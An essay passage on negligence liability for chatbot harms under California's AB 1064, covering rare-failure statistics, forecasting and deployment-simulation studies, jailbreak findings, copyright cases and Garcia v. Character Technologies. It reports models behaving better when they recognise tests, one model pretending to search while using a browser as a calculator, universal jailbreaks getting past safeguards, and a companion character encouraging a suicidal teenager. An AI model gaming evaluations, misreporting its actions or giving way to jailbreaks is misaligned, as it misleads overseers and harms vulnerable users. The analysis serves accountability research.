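The rule gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. After 30,000 clean conversations, the true rate may be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion, and the test alone cannot distinguish them. This leaves a gap in the reading of AB 1064 that seemed to fit its findings best, under which a chatbot fails if competent testing would have revealed the behaviour. An operator could run a modest test, find nothing and argue that it had complied, while its service produced thousands of harmful outputs a day. A law of this kind needs to specify how large the test must be or what failure rate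 it must rule out.

Running more tests quickly becomes expensive. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and the hypothetical service's rate of harmful outputs falls within that range.

### How the assumptions break

Failures are rarely independent. Suppose that a faulty update goes out on one day in a hundred and causes 1,000 failures before engineers withdraw it. The average is still ten a day, but 99 days out of 100 pass without incident, and a test that the company ran before the update would not reveal the fault. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of ChatGPT conversations, found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more within the life of one model than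 between that model and the next, though changes to the system's hidden instructions may explain part of this. Test results are also not independent if the tester runs 300 prompts a hundred times each, because the repeated runs measure the failure rate on those prompts precisely but provide little information about other prompts.

The second assumption is that the tests resemble real use. A failure rate applies to a particular mix of conversations, and small differences in wording can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the most effective rewording. A tester who had tried only the original wording would have seen almost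 no danger. An estimate as small as the first is shaky, but the estimates for many other requests also changed by several orders of magnitude.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better in tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. It was much less likely to raise the subject unprompted while working.

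A third problem is that the grader, usually another model, can misjudge which replies are harmful. If it misses half of the harmful replies, the ceiling on the failure rate after a clean test doubles to 6/n. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 and the true failure rate is 1 in 10 million, false alarms will outnumber real failures by about a thousand to one. Human graders also disagree with one another. In an OpenAI study of sensitive conversations, clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply only 71–77% of the time.

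### Forecasting failures that no test has yet produced

A test that records only whether each reply was harmful misses how likely a harmful reply was. A prompt that drew a refusal may have had a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, or a one-in-ten chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used these probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale than they had tested.

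The researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they computed the probability p that the model under test would reply with one particular sentence of harmful instructions. Using only 100 to 1,000 of the prompts, they then forecast the highest probability that would turn up among 10,000 to 90,000. To do this, they converted each p into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the highest score among n prompts rises in roughly a straight line as log n grows, a result from the statistics of extreme events. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the small sample and extended it to make the forecast.

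Across all settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter because they lead developers to think the risk is lower than it is.

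Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each prompt has its own probability. The formula above then becomes

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N).

Forecasts for up to 500,000 prompts, based on tests of 1,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is too inaccurate for an accountant setting aside money to pay claims. It is often accurate enough to judge whether a reasonable developer should have expected harmful outputs, because the rates in dispute can differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

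The study is seriously limited because its small and large samples came from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt to each model. Its forecasts also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while a popular service may handle a million times as many conversations as its developer tested.

Later work has made the probabilities of rare harmful replies easier to measure. Angell and colleagues first showed that checking a single reply per request misses many requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose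 from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Generating 10,000 replies to every request is slow, so the team used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create a version that produces harmful replies far more often, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference in probability. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the team could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. In general, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than if they had sampled the original model directly.

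*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes software that learns which inputs tend to cause errors, tests those inputs more often, and adjusts its estimate of the failure rate to account for the extra testing. At failure rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, its estimates had a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Models that all scored above 99.9% had failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4, a difference that ordinary scores don't show.

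In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If 1 prompt in 10 draws a reply longer than 1,000 words, 1 in 10 of those replies exceeds 2,000 words, and 1 in 10 of those exceeds 4,000, then the chance of a reply longer than 4,000 words is 1 in 1,000. The tester never has to search for anything rarer than 1 in 10, and only needs to be able to send prompts and read replies. The team applied the method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, with as few as 200 evaluations. However, they measured excessive length and repetition, which waste computing power but do not injure anyone. They also warn that their probabilities hold for artificial prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

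By late 2026, a developer could hardly argue that rare failures are impossible to estimate in principle. But none of these studies forecast how often a chatbot encourages a lonely fifteen-year-old to hurt himself after weeks of conversation. They used single exchanges and mostly blunt requests, so a plaintiff who cited them would still have to show that the methods work in that setting.

### Stress tests and real conversations

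Companies can draw evidence from their own users' conversations, which outside researchers lack. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 1,500 and 700 people per million weekly users. The company calls the estimates preliminary because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The estimates measure how often users show these signs, not how badly the chatbot responds, but they make it very hard to argue that an encounter with a suicidal user was unexpected.

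OpenAI also tested the updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type. Automated graders found that its replies met the company's standards in 91% of conversations about self-harm and suicide (up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5), 92% of those about psychosis, mania and similar problems (up from 27%), and 97% of those about emotional reliance on the chatbot (up from 50%). OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to provoke bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use, so the first result does not mean that ChatGPT has a 9% chance of failing a suicidal user. A reply could also fall short of the standards without encouraging anyone to do anything.

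A low failure rate across all messages can obscure a much higher rate among a small share of them. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot gave harmful replies to one in a hundred of those messages and to no others, its developer could truthfully report an overall failure rate of only 1 in 200,000.

### Why long conversations are riskier

In its findings for AB 1064, the legislature stated that safeguards work less well in long conversations. Part of the added risk comes simply from the number of replies, since each one could be harmful. If each reply has a probability q of being harmful, a conversation of k replies has a 1 − (1 − q)^k chance of containing at least one harmful reply. If q is 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 0.5% for a conversation of 500 replies.

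The greater danger is that q, the chance that any one reply is harmful, rises during a conversation, because a role-play that has run for weeks may resemble none of the examples used in safety training. If q rises to 1 in 1,000 after the first 100 replies of a 500-reply role-play, the remaining 400 replies carry about a 33% chance of at least one harmful output. A tester who used only short conversations would not have detected the increase.

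OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness before its October 2025 update. For that update, it built a set of long conversations from real situations, again choosing those most likely to fail, and it estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. How reassuring this is depends on whether the figure counts conversations or replies. If 95% of conversations contain no failure, one difficult conversation in twenty still goes wrong. If 95% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one failure in twenty difficult replies. Either way, OpenAI had identified the problem and could measure it, so later failures of this kind are harder to call unforeseeable.

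### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The best evidence on foresight comes from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Before releasing a model, the company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. A grader then counts the cases of misbehaviour. Because the conversations are real, they include long and odd ones that no tester would have invented. After release, the company repeats the count on the new model's actual conversations and compares the two counts.

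Williams and colleagues tested the method on four models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made their final forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The table gives rates for five of these categories, in harmful replies per 100,000.

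| Kind of reply | Forecast | Measured, March 2026 | Previous model (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Disallowed sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 7.2 |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |

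If a service sent a hypothetical 100 million replies a day, a rate of 3.7 in 100,000 would mean 3,700 unsafe replies about self-harm every day. The table's figures cover only the "Thinking" versions of the models and users who let OpenAI use their data, and they do not separate children from adults. Even so, a company with these figures would struggle to argue that another unsafe reply was unexpected.

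*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's June 2026 summary of the work, reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. The worst forecast underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, which engineers can reduce. Assuming the old model's rates would continue worked about as well on average. The simulation was better mainly where rates changed substantially, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such categories. Neither approach anticipated the rise in replies that encourage emotional dependence, which became about two and a half times as common.

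The same study shows why stress tests cannot replace this kind of measurement. On prompts that had provoked bad replies before, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm 1.3% of the time, roughly 350 times its rate in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the stress-test rate rose from 5.1% to 7.2%, while the real rate hardly changed. Stress tests are still necessary for the rarest failures. OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which is also the failure rate in the invented example of a chatbot that mishandles one in a hundred suicidal messages. A company could measure rarer failures by sampling more heavily from conversations about self-harm, where failures would be common enough to count, and then correcting for the oversampling.

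In a companion blog post, OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it. Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 chats that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An expert witness for a plaintiff could therefore produce a rough estimate without OpenAI's records.

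When one company builds the model and another runs the chatbot, each may hold only part of the evidence. The operator has the conversations needed for a simulation, while the developer has the weights needed to build Angell's unsafe twin. AB 1064 placed its duty only on operators. An operator that licensed its model could have replayed its own users' conversations before switching to a new version, but could not have looked inside the model for failures too rare to appear in those conversations.

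## Harmful outputs obtained with new adversarial prompts

Replaying last month's conversations through a new model is a good way to predict how it will treat ordinary users, but not how it will respond to someone who persistently tries to get a forbidden answer. The inputs such people write are adversarial prompts, often called jailbreaks. Loesel's second objection to AB 1064 is that a company could hardly have foreseen the output of such a prompt if nobody had seen the prompt before.

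### A new prompt and a familiar class of attack

Loesel's objection assumes that the company must foresee the prompt. Under *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the company need only foresee the kind of harm, not how it comes about, and the wording of a prompt is part of how it comes about.

Most new adversarial prompts belong to a known class of attack, meaning a group of prompts that exploit the same weakness in a model or its filters. Once researchers have published several examples from a class, a developer should expect more, even though it cannot predict the exact wording of the next one.

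It is hard to decide how broadly to define the class, just as it is hard to decide what counts as a "kind" of harm. "Someone will try to trick the chatbot" covers every possible attack, so foreseeability would no longer exclude anything. If the class contains only a single prompt, every attack is unforeseeable until someone has used it. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the description points to a precaution. An engineer can do little with the knowledge that people attack chatbots, but if she learns that safeguards weaken on a certain type of input, she can add such inputs to the safety training or build a filter that detects them.

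By that test, the few unforeseeable attacks are the first ones to exploit a weakness that nobody had noticed. The developer's position is strongest in these cases, and European law has a development-risk defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. But even a new class of attack may not excuse a developer that never checked its model's replies, because a filter on replies can catch a harmful one whatever prompt produced it.

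### What official testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Testers at the institute, a government body, posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

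The effort required to bypass safeguards has changed greatly for at least some systems. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The second system required a new attack that took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

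That comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The testers found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and the institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them. This is the most useful finding for a plaintiff because it suggests that worthwhile precautions exist.

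International assessments also find that safeguards are improving but remain unreliable. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that attacks using malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads were succeeding less often. Safeguards against misuse nevertheless "remain fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*. The full report of February 2026 reached much the same conclusion. Many safeguards are improving, but risk management techniques "remain fallible", according to its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

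So Loesel is right that determined experts still get through, although the institute's published results do not cover teenagers using companion chatbots.

The results also show a weakness in the reading of AB 1064 that depends on what competent testing would have revealed. If competent testing means giving government specialists unlimited time, it would have revealed a failure in every system, and this reading becomes as strict as the strictest one. If it means trying every publicly known attack, the system that testers broke in 10 minutes fails, and the one that took them seven hours may pass. A statute could settle this in one sentence by specifying how much skill and time a tester should have.

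### When the attacker is the wrongdoer

If an attacker uses a chatbot's answer to injure somebody, the chatbot's developer may argue that the attacker's wrongful act is a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability for its own carelessness.

The general common-law rule favors developers. A landlord case in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* sets out the rule that private citizens ordinarily need not protect others from criminals, because it would be unfair to make them answer for the "unanticipated criminal acts of third parties". This reasoning depends mostly on the acts being unanticipated. The same passage allows people to assume that others will obey the law only if they have no reason to expect otherwise, and a company that pays staff to look for jailbreaks clearly has such a reason.

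American courts use a rule from the second Restatement of Torts for a third person's acts that the defendant should have expected. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (2d.) § 449*, "Tortious or Criminal Acts the Probability of Which Makes Actor's Conduct ...", such an act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime, when its likelihood is a hazard that makes the defendant negligent. For example, a burglary does not excuse a night watchman who fell asleep on duty, because he was hired to guard against burglars.

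The Supreme Court of California approved an earlier version of this rule decades ago. In *Reenders v. City of Ontario* (1977), the California Court of Appeal stated the modern principle more broadly: an intervening act does not relieve a defendant of liability if it was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the defendant's negligent conduct. Adversarial prompts fit both versions. Developers build misuse safeguards because people will try to misuse the model, so they can hardly call such attempts unexpected.

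But section 449 only takes an excuse away from a defendant whose conduct was already negligent. A developer that took every precaution worth its cost is not liable in negligence for a successful attack, however predictable the attack was. Plaintiffs therefore cannot establish negligence just by proving that jailbreaks are common.

Two California cases show how much the duty to guard against misuse by others depends on the danger. In *Richards v. Stanley*, the Supreme Court of California held that a car owner does not ordinarily owe other road users a duty to remove the ignition key in case a thief drives badly. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the same court imposed a duty of care on contractors who had left a bulldozer unlocked. Young men had started it and could not stop it. Meddling was foreseeable in both cases, but a runaway bulldozer is far more dangerous than a stolen car,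 and the person who starts it is more likely to lose control. By analogy, a developer should guard dangerous technical instructions much more closely than rude poems, even if the same attack would extract both.

### Expected attacks and imperfect security

Courts have already decided cases about businesses that expect attacks but cannot stop them all. A hospital that stores personal records on computers connected to the internet knows that criminals will try to break in, but not which flaw they will find. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group sued their employer after thieves stole their data and filed false tax returns in their names. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the employer owed them reasonable care in storing the data, and that the thieves' crimes did not remove that duty.

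Reasonable care does not require perfect security. The employees in *Dittman* alleged that their employer lacked measures such as encryption and adequate firewalls, and they still had to prove their case after the court held that the employer owed them a duty of care. A company that ignores a published flaw for months is in a much worse position than one whose attackers used a flaw that nobody had reported. The institute's two tests differ in the same way, since the 10-minute attack relied on a public vulnerability that the developer could have fixed, while the seven-hour attack required a new one.

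The comparison is imperfect. Engineers can usually fix a software flaw completely, but retraining a model only makes similar attacks less likely to succeed, and this difference helps the developer. It hurts the developer that a model composes the harmful text itself, while a hospital only loses data that criminals wanted. The main dispute in two copyright cases against OpenAI is who should count as the source of that text.

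### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its evidence included outputs that repeated its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI moved to dismiss on 26 February 2024 (The Fashion Law, *New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation, et al*). It alleged that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI argued that ordinary people do not use ChatGPT in this way.

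The newspaper's claims included contributory infringement, which made a company liable for its users' copying if it contributed to the copying and knew, or had reason to know, about it. Judge Sidney Stein let this claim proceed on 4 April 2025. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that he relied on more than 100 pages of example outputs and on allegations of "widely publicized" infringement by users. He also noted that the Times had warned the defendants. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Motion to Dismiss Copyright Claims*, he found it plausible that OpenAI had "constructive, if not actual, knowledge" of what users were doing, meaning that it at least should have known.

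The judge looked at the general pattern and did not require advance knowledge of each prompt. However, at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. He did not find that real users had infringed or that the newspaper had tested the product fairly.

The ruling has since lost most of its practical effect. The newspapers gave up this theory of contributory infringement after the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, about an internet provider whose customers copied music. Judge Stein permanently dismissed it in August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). In American copyright law, having reason to know that users will misuse a product therefore no longer supports the claim that the Times first brought. *Cox* did not change section 449, which is part of negligence law.

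The newspapers' other claims continue, and OpenAI now argues that verbatim outputs are rare. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats. That is 1.2 per million, or 120 a day for a hypothetical service with 100 million chats a day. The rate supports OpenAI's argument, but it also makes such outputs predictable. It is weak evidence about users who set out to obtain an article, since they may be a tiny part of the sample. Judge Stein had not yet ruled on the motion in early November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

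### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers simply asked ChatGPT for the lyrics, partly through customised versions with web search switched off. They received recognisable lyrics, often mixed with invented lines. OpenAI argued that only the user makes such a copy, because the prompt largely determines the content and starts an automated process.

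The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) rejected this argument on 11 November 2025 in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The judges asked who had controlled the copying. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the models and carried out the training that made them memorise the songs. The prompts were simple and supplied none of the lyrics, so the user did not become the copier by prompting the model. The judges added that control might pass to a user who *provokes* an output, but they did not have to decide when that happens, which is the most important question for adversarial prompts.

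The judges also rejected OpenAI's argument that, because its outputs vary at random, what it made available did not match what users received. They said the possibility of retrieving the lyrics was enough. They held OpenAI liable even though they noted that researchers had found no complete way to stop models from repeating memorised text.

To award damages, the court also had to find fault, and it found at least negligence. OpenAI had known since 2021 that its models could memorise training data, because outside researchers had shown it with an earlier model and OpenAI had confirmed their results. One of them worked for OpenAI when the study came out. Knowledge of this general weakness was enough, even though the study did not cover the nine songs or the prompts that GEMA's lawyers used. The court also refused OpenAI a six-month grace period, because GEMA had sent a formal warning a year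 earlier and OpenAI itself said that a new model takes six months to train.

The same court went a little further in July 2026, in a case against the music generator Suno. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that Suno called GEMA's prompts "complex" and "deliberately aimed at infringing copyright". GEMA had entered identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs closest to the originals. The judges still considered the prompts simple and attributed the outputs to the model's training data and architecture. Neither judgment is final, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that the OpenAI case is pending before Munich's higher court.

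Only some of this would help someone injured by a chatbot's output. A copyright owner can normally stop an infringing copy without proving that the infringer was careless, so one match in 176 attempts may be enough. In a negligence claim, the rarity of the output would affect whether a precaution was worth taking. The German approach to control also does not bind American courts. Its reasoning about knowledge is easier to apply to negligence, because it matches what negligence law already holds about kinds of harm. The distinction between asking and provoking is also easier to apply, because a company cannot blame an attacker when its chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a plain question.

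### How far an attacker's skill should excuse the developer

The case for shifting responsibility from the developer to the attacker is strongest when the attacker is skilled and malicious. Such an attacker chooses the target, breaks the terms of use and knows what he wants the answer for. Few people could carry out an attack that took a specialist seven hours, and someone with that ability might have found the same information elsewhere, so the chatbot may not have caused the harm. If the attacker injures himself, his claim looks weak, though a distressed user who gets round a safeguard deserves different treatment. A company that must pay for every successful attack will also probably refuse more legitimate questions from other users.

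One problem with this argument is that attacks spread easily. Only the person who finds an attack needs skill, and once they publish it, others can copy it in minutes. A bystander injured as a result has done nothing wrong, and the attacker may have no money to compensate them. Section 449 allows a court to hold a careless company liable without excusing the attacker.

For a known and continuing class of attack, the better approach is to ask what defences the company maintained. Developers increasingly combine several layers, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring after release, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm. Monitoring matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the other layers, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company suspends the account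 after 20 suspicious attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. Real attackers have better chances because they learn from their failures and open new accounts, but suspension still helps.

How quickly a company fixes a reported jailbreak also matters. Once someone reports a new prompt, the company has notice of that particular attack as well as of its class. It should be able to update a filter much faster than it can retrain a model, so the six months that OpenAI needs for training would be a poor excuse for leaving the jailbreak open.

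Developers that publish their models' weights cannot repair copies that others already hold. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic techniques cheaply undo the training that makes these models refuse requests, and that users can switch off additional monitoring. The developer must therefore take most precautions before release, including deciding whether to release the weights at all. An operator that builds a chatbot on such a model can still add filters, watch for repeated attacks and fix weaknesses that people report.

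## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the risk created by release

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, over the death of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III. By her account, he used the app much as the company intended, so the company could hardly blame an attacker. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando, Florida, held that she had adequately alleged a duty of care. The judge based that duty on the foreseeable risk the defendants had created by releasing the app, and did not ask whether they could have predicted what it would write.

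### What Garcia alleged

In the *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out Garcia's account. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children twelve and over. He mostly talked with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. The characters stuttered, appeared to be typing and often insisted that they were real people.

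Garcia alleged that Sewell had become addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left his school basketball team, and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen character. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and attributed his troubles to social media. His parents took away his phone on 23 February 2024. Five days later he found it, told the character he loved her, and asked what she would say if he could "come home right now". The character replied, "please do my sweet king". He died by suicide soon afterwards.

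Neither of those last messages mentions death, so a filter that inspected only the reply would have had no reason to block it. But in an earlier conversation, Sewell had called his world cruel and promised the character that he would keep living and try to get back to her. Someone who had read both conversations might have seen the danger. California's legislature described this weakness, safeguards that miss indirect expressions of distress, in the findings of AB 1064 that cited the case.

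Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet, though she later agreed to drop Alphabet. Her claims included strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, and deceptive trade practices. Her original *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) alleged that Character Technologies knew or should have known that the app would harm "a significant number of its minor customers", and that a safer design would have cost little or nothing extra. In Learned Hand's formula, she was alleging a high probability of harm (P) and a low burden of precaution (B), and neither allegation depended on the company being able to predict a particular reply.

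Garcia's lawyers called language models "probabilistic systems" to argue that a user who invents a character only guides its replies, while the company's model generates them. They also reported a test in which a character behaved sexually although its creator had instructed it not to. Their testing began in June 2024, so it cannot establish how the app behaved while Sewell was using it, but it suggests that the company could have looked for such failures without much effort.

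### Florida's zone-of-risk test

The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty. Under Florida law, a defendant is not liable for the suicide of someone to whom it owed no legal duty. A defendant can take on such a duty by assuming custody and control, as a hospital does when it admits a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. She relied instead on the company's control over the app, and Conway noted that she had cited no authority for treating such control as enough.

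Conway found a duty on a different basis. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp* (1992), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a duty arises whenever human activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". A judge applying *McCain* asks whether the defendant's conduct foreseeably created such a risk, called a "zone of risk". Under a later Florida decision, the defendant must also have been in a position to control the risk.

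Conway applied the test in only a few sentences. She wrote that the complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's inherent risks. She concluded that they had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public" and were in a position to control it, so they had a duty to lessen the risk or see that sufficient precautions were taken against it.

Under this reasoning, the relevant conduct is the release, not the words of any one conversation. California judges decide duty at a similar level of generality under *Cabral*. Loesel's objections to AB 1064 therefore have little force at this stage of a Florida negligence case.

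A developer has more room to dispute the control requirement, since nobody fully controls a model that picks its words partly at random. But a company can control a risk without controlling each output, for example by checking users' ages or withdrawing the product. Garcia alleged that people who created characters could never read other users' conversations with those characters, which left only the company able to monitor them.

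The zone-of-risk test is so broad that it will probably exclude very few companion chatbots. Meeting the test is not enough to make a developer liable, however, and Garcia would still have had to prove that the defendants failed to take reasonable precautions.

### What the developers allegedly knew

According to Garcia, the defendants knew of the danger before Character Technologies existed. The company's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Shazeer and De Freitas left that November and launched Character.AI in September 2022. Garcia alleged that they left to get around Google's standards.

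These allegations make the founders look worse than those of an ordinary start-up, but Garcia's theory of foreseeability may not depend on them. The warning Conway quotes comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper that any later developer could have read, so a plaintiff could cite it against a company with no connection to Google.

The warning is also very general. It concerns people who read intention and accountability into text that has neither, a problem only loosely related to a teenager's suicide. After *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a court could describe the foreseeable harm broadly, as emotional injury to users who take a character for a person, or narrowly, as self-harm. Conway did not have to choose, because *McCain* requires only a generalized risk. A jury deciding whether the company had been careless would have needed much better evidence of how likely and serious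 the harm was.

Knowledge mattered more to the claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, because a plaintiff must prove actual knowledge, not just that Google should have known. Conway held that the alleged internal reports on LaMDA's defects amounted to more than ignored "red flags". If true, the allegations supported a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

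Conway also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and supplied computing power it could not have run without. The claim would have failed if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. On the aiding claim, she distinguished Google from Twitter because Google had allegedly tailored its services to one customer, while Twitter had given terrorists the same service as everyone else.

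Conway's reasoning, unlike AB 1064, would let a plaintiff sue a developer that helped build its model into a chatbot someone else operates. A developer that sells every customer the same access on standard terms would have a stronger defence, at least against the aiding claim.

### Defects in the app and ideas in the conversation

Strict liability in Florida applies only to products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, whose examples of products are objects such as cars and chairs. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, images and words as products. They have rejected product liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing and over the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*.

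But a Florida trial court had allowed a product liability claim over the app of Lyft, a ride-hailing company. The plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver and alleged that the app's design distracted the driver. The claim concerned how the app worked and did not depend on the ideas it conveyed.

Conway separated Garcia's complaints about the app's content from those about its design. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app". She reasoned that although the conversations may have harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

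The distinction protects authors and publishers from liability without fault for what readers do with an idea. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, which expresses much of its design in words, including mannerisms cited in the complaint such as writing "Uhm". Conway's last step also strongly favors plaintiffs. A better filter could in principle have stopped almost any harmful conversation, so almost any complaint about content can become a complaint about design.

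Failure rates don't fit clearly into either category. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in 10,000, and affordable training would have cut this to one in a million. A plaintiff would call the difference a design defect because it results from how the company trained the model for all its users. The company would reply that the plaintiff is complaining about what the model says. The plaintiff probably has the better argument, but the order doesn't resolve the question. A missing age check is much simpler to litigate because a plaintiff can prove it was missing without estimating a failure rate. In any case, Conway's limit applies to the product liability claims, and a plaintiff suing in negligence doesn't have to prove that a chatbot is a product.

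### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway agreed that a company may assert its users' rights, as a beer seller once did in challenging a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she was not persuaded that the chatbot's output was speech.

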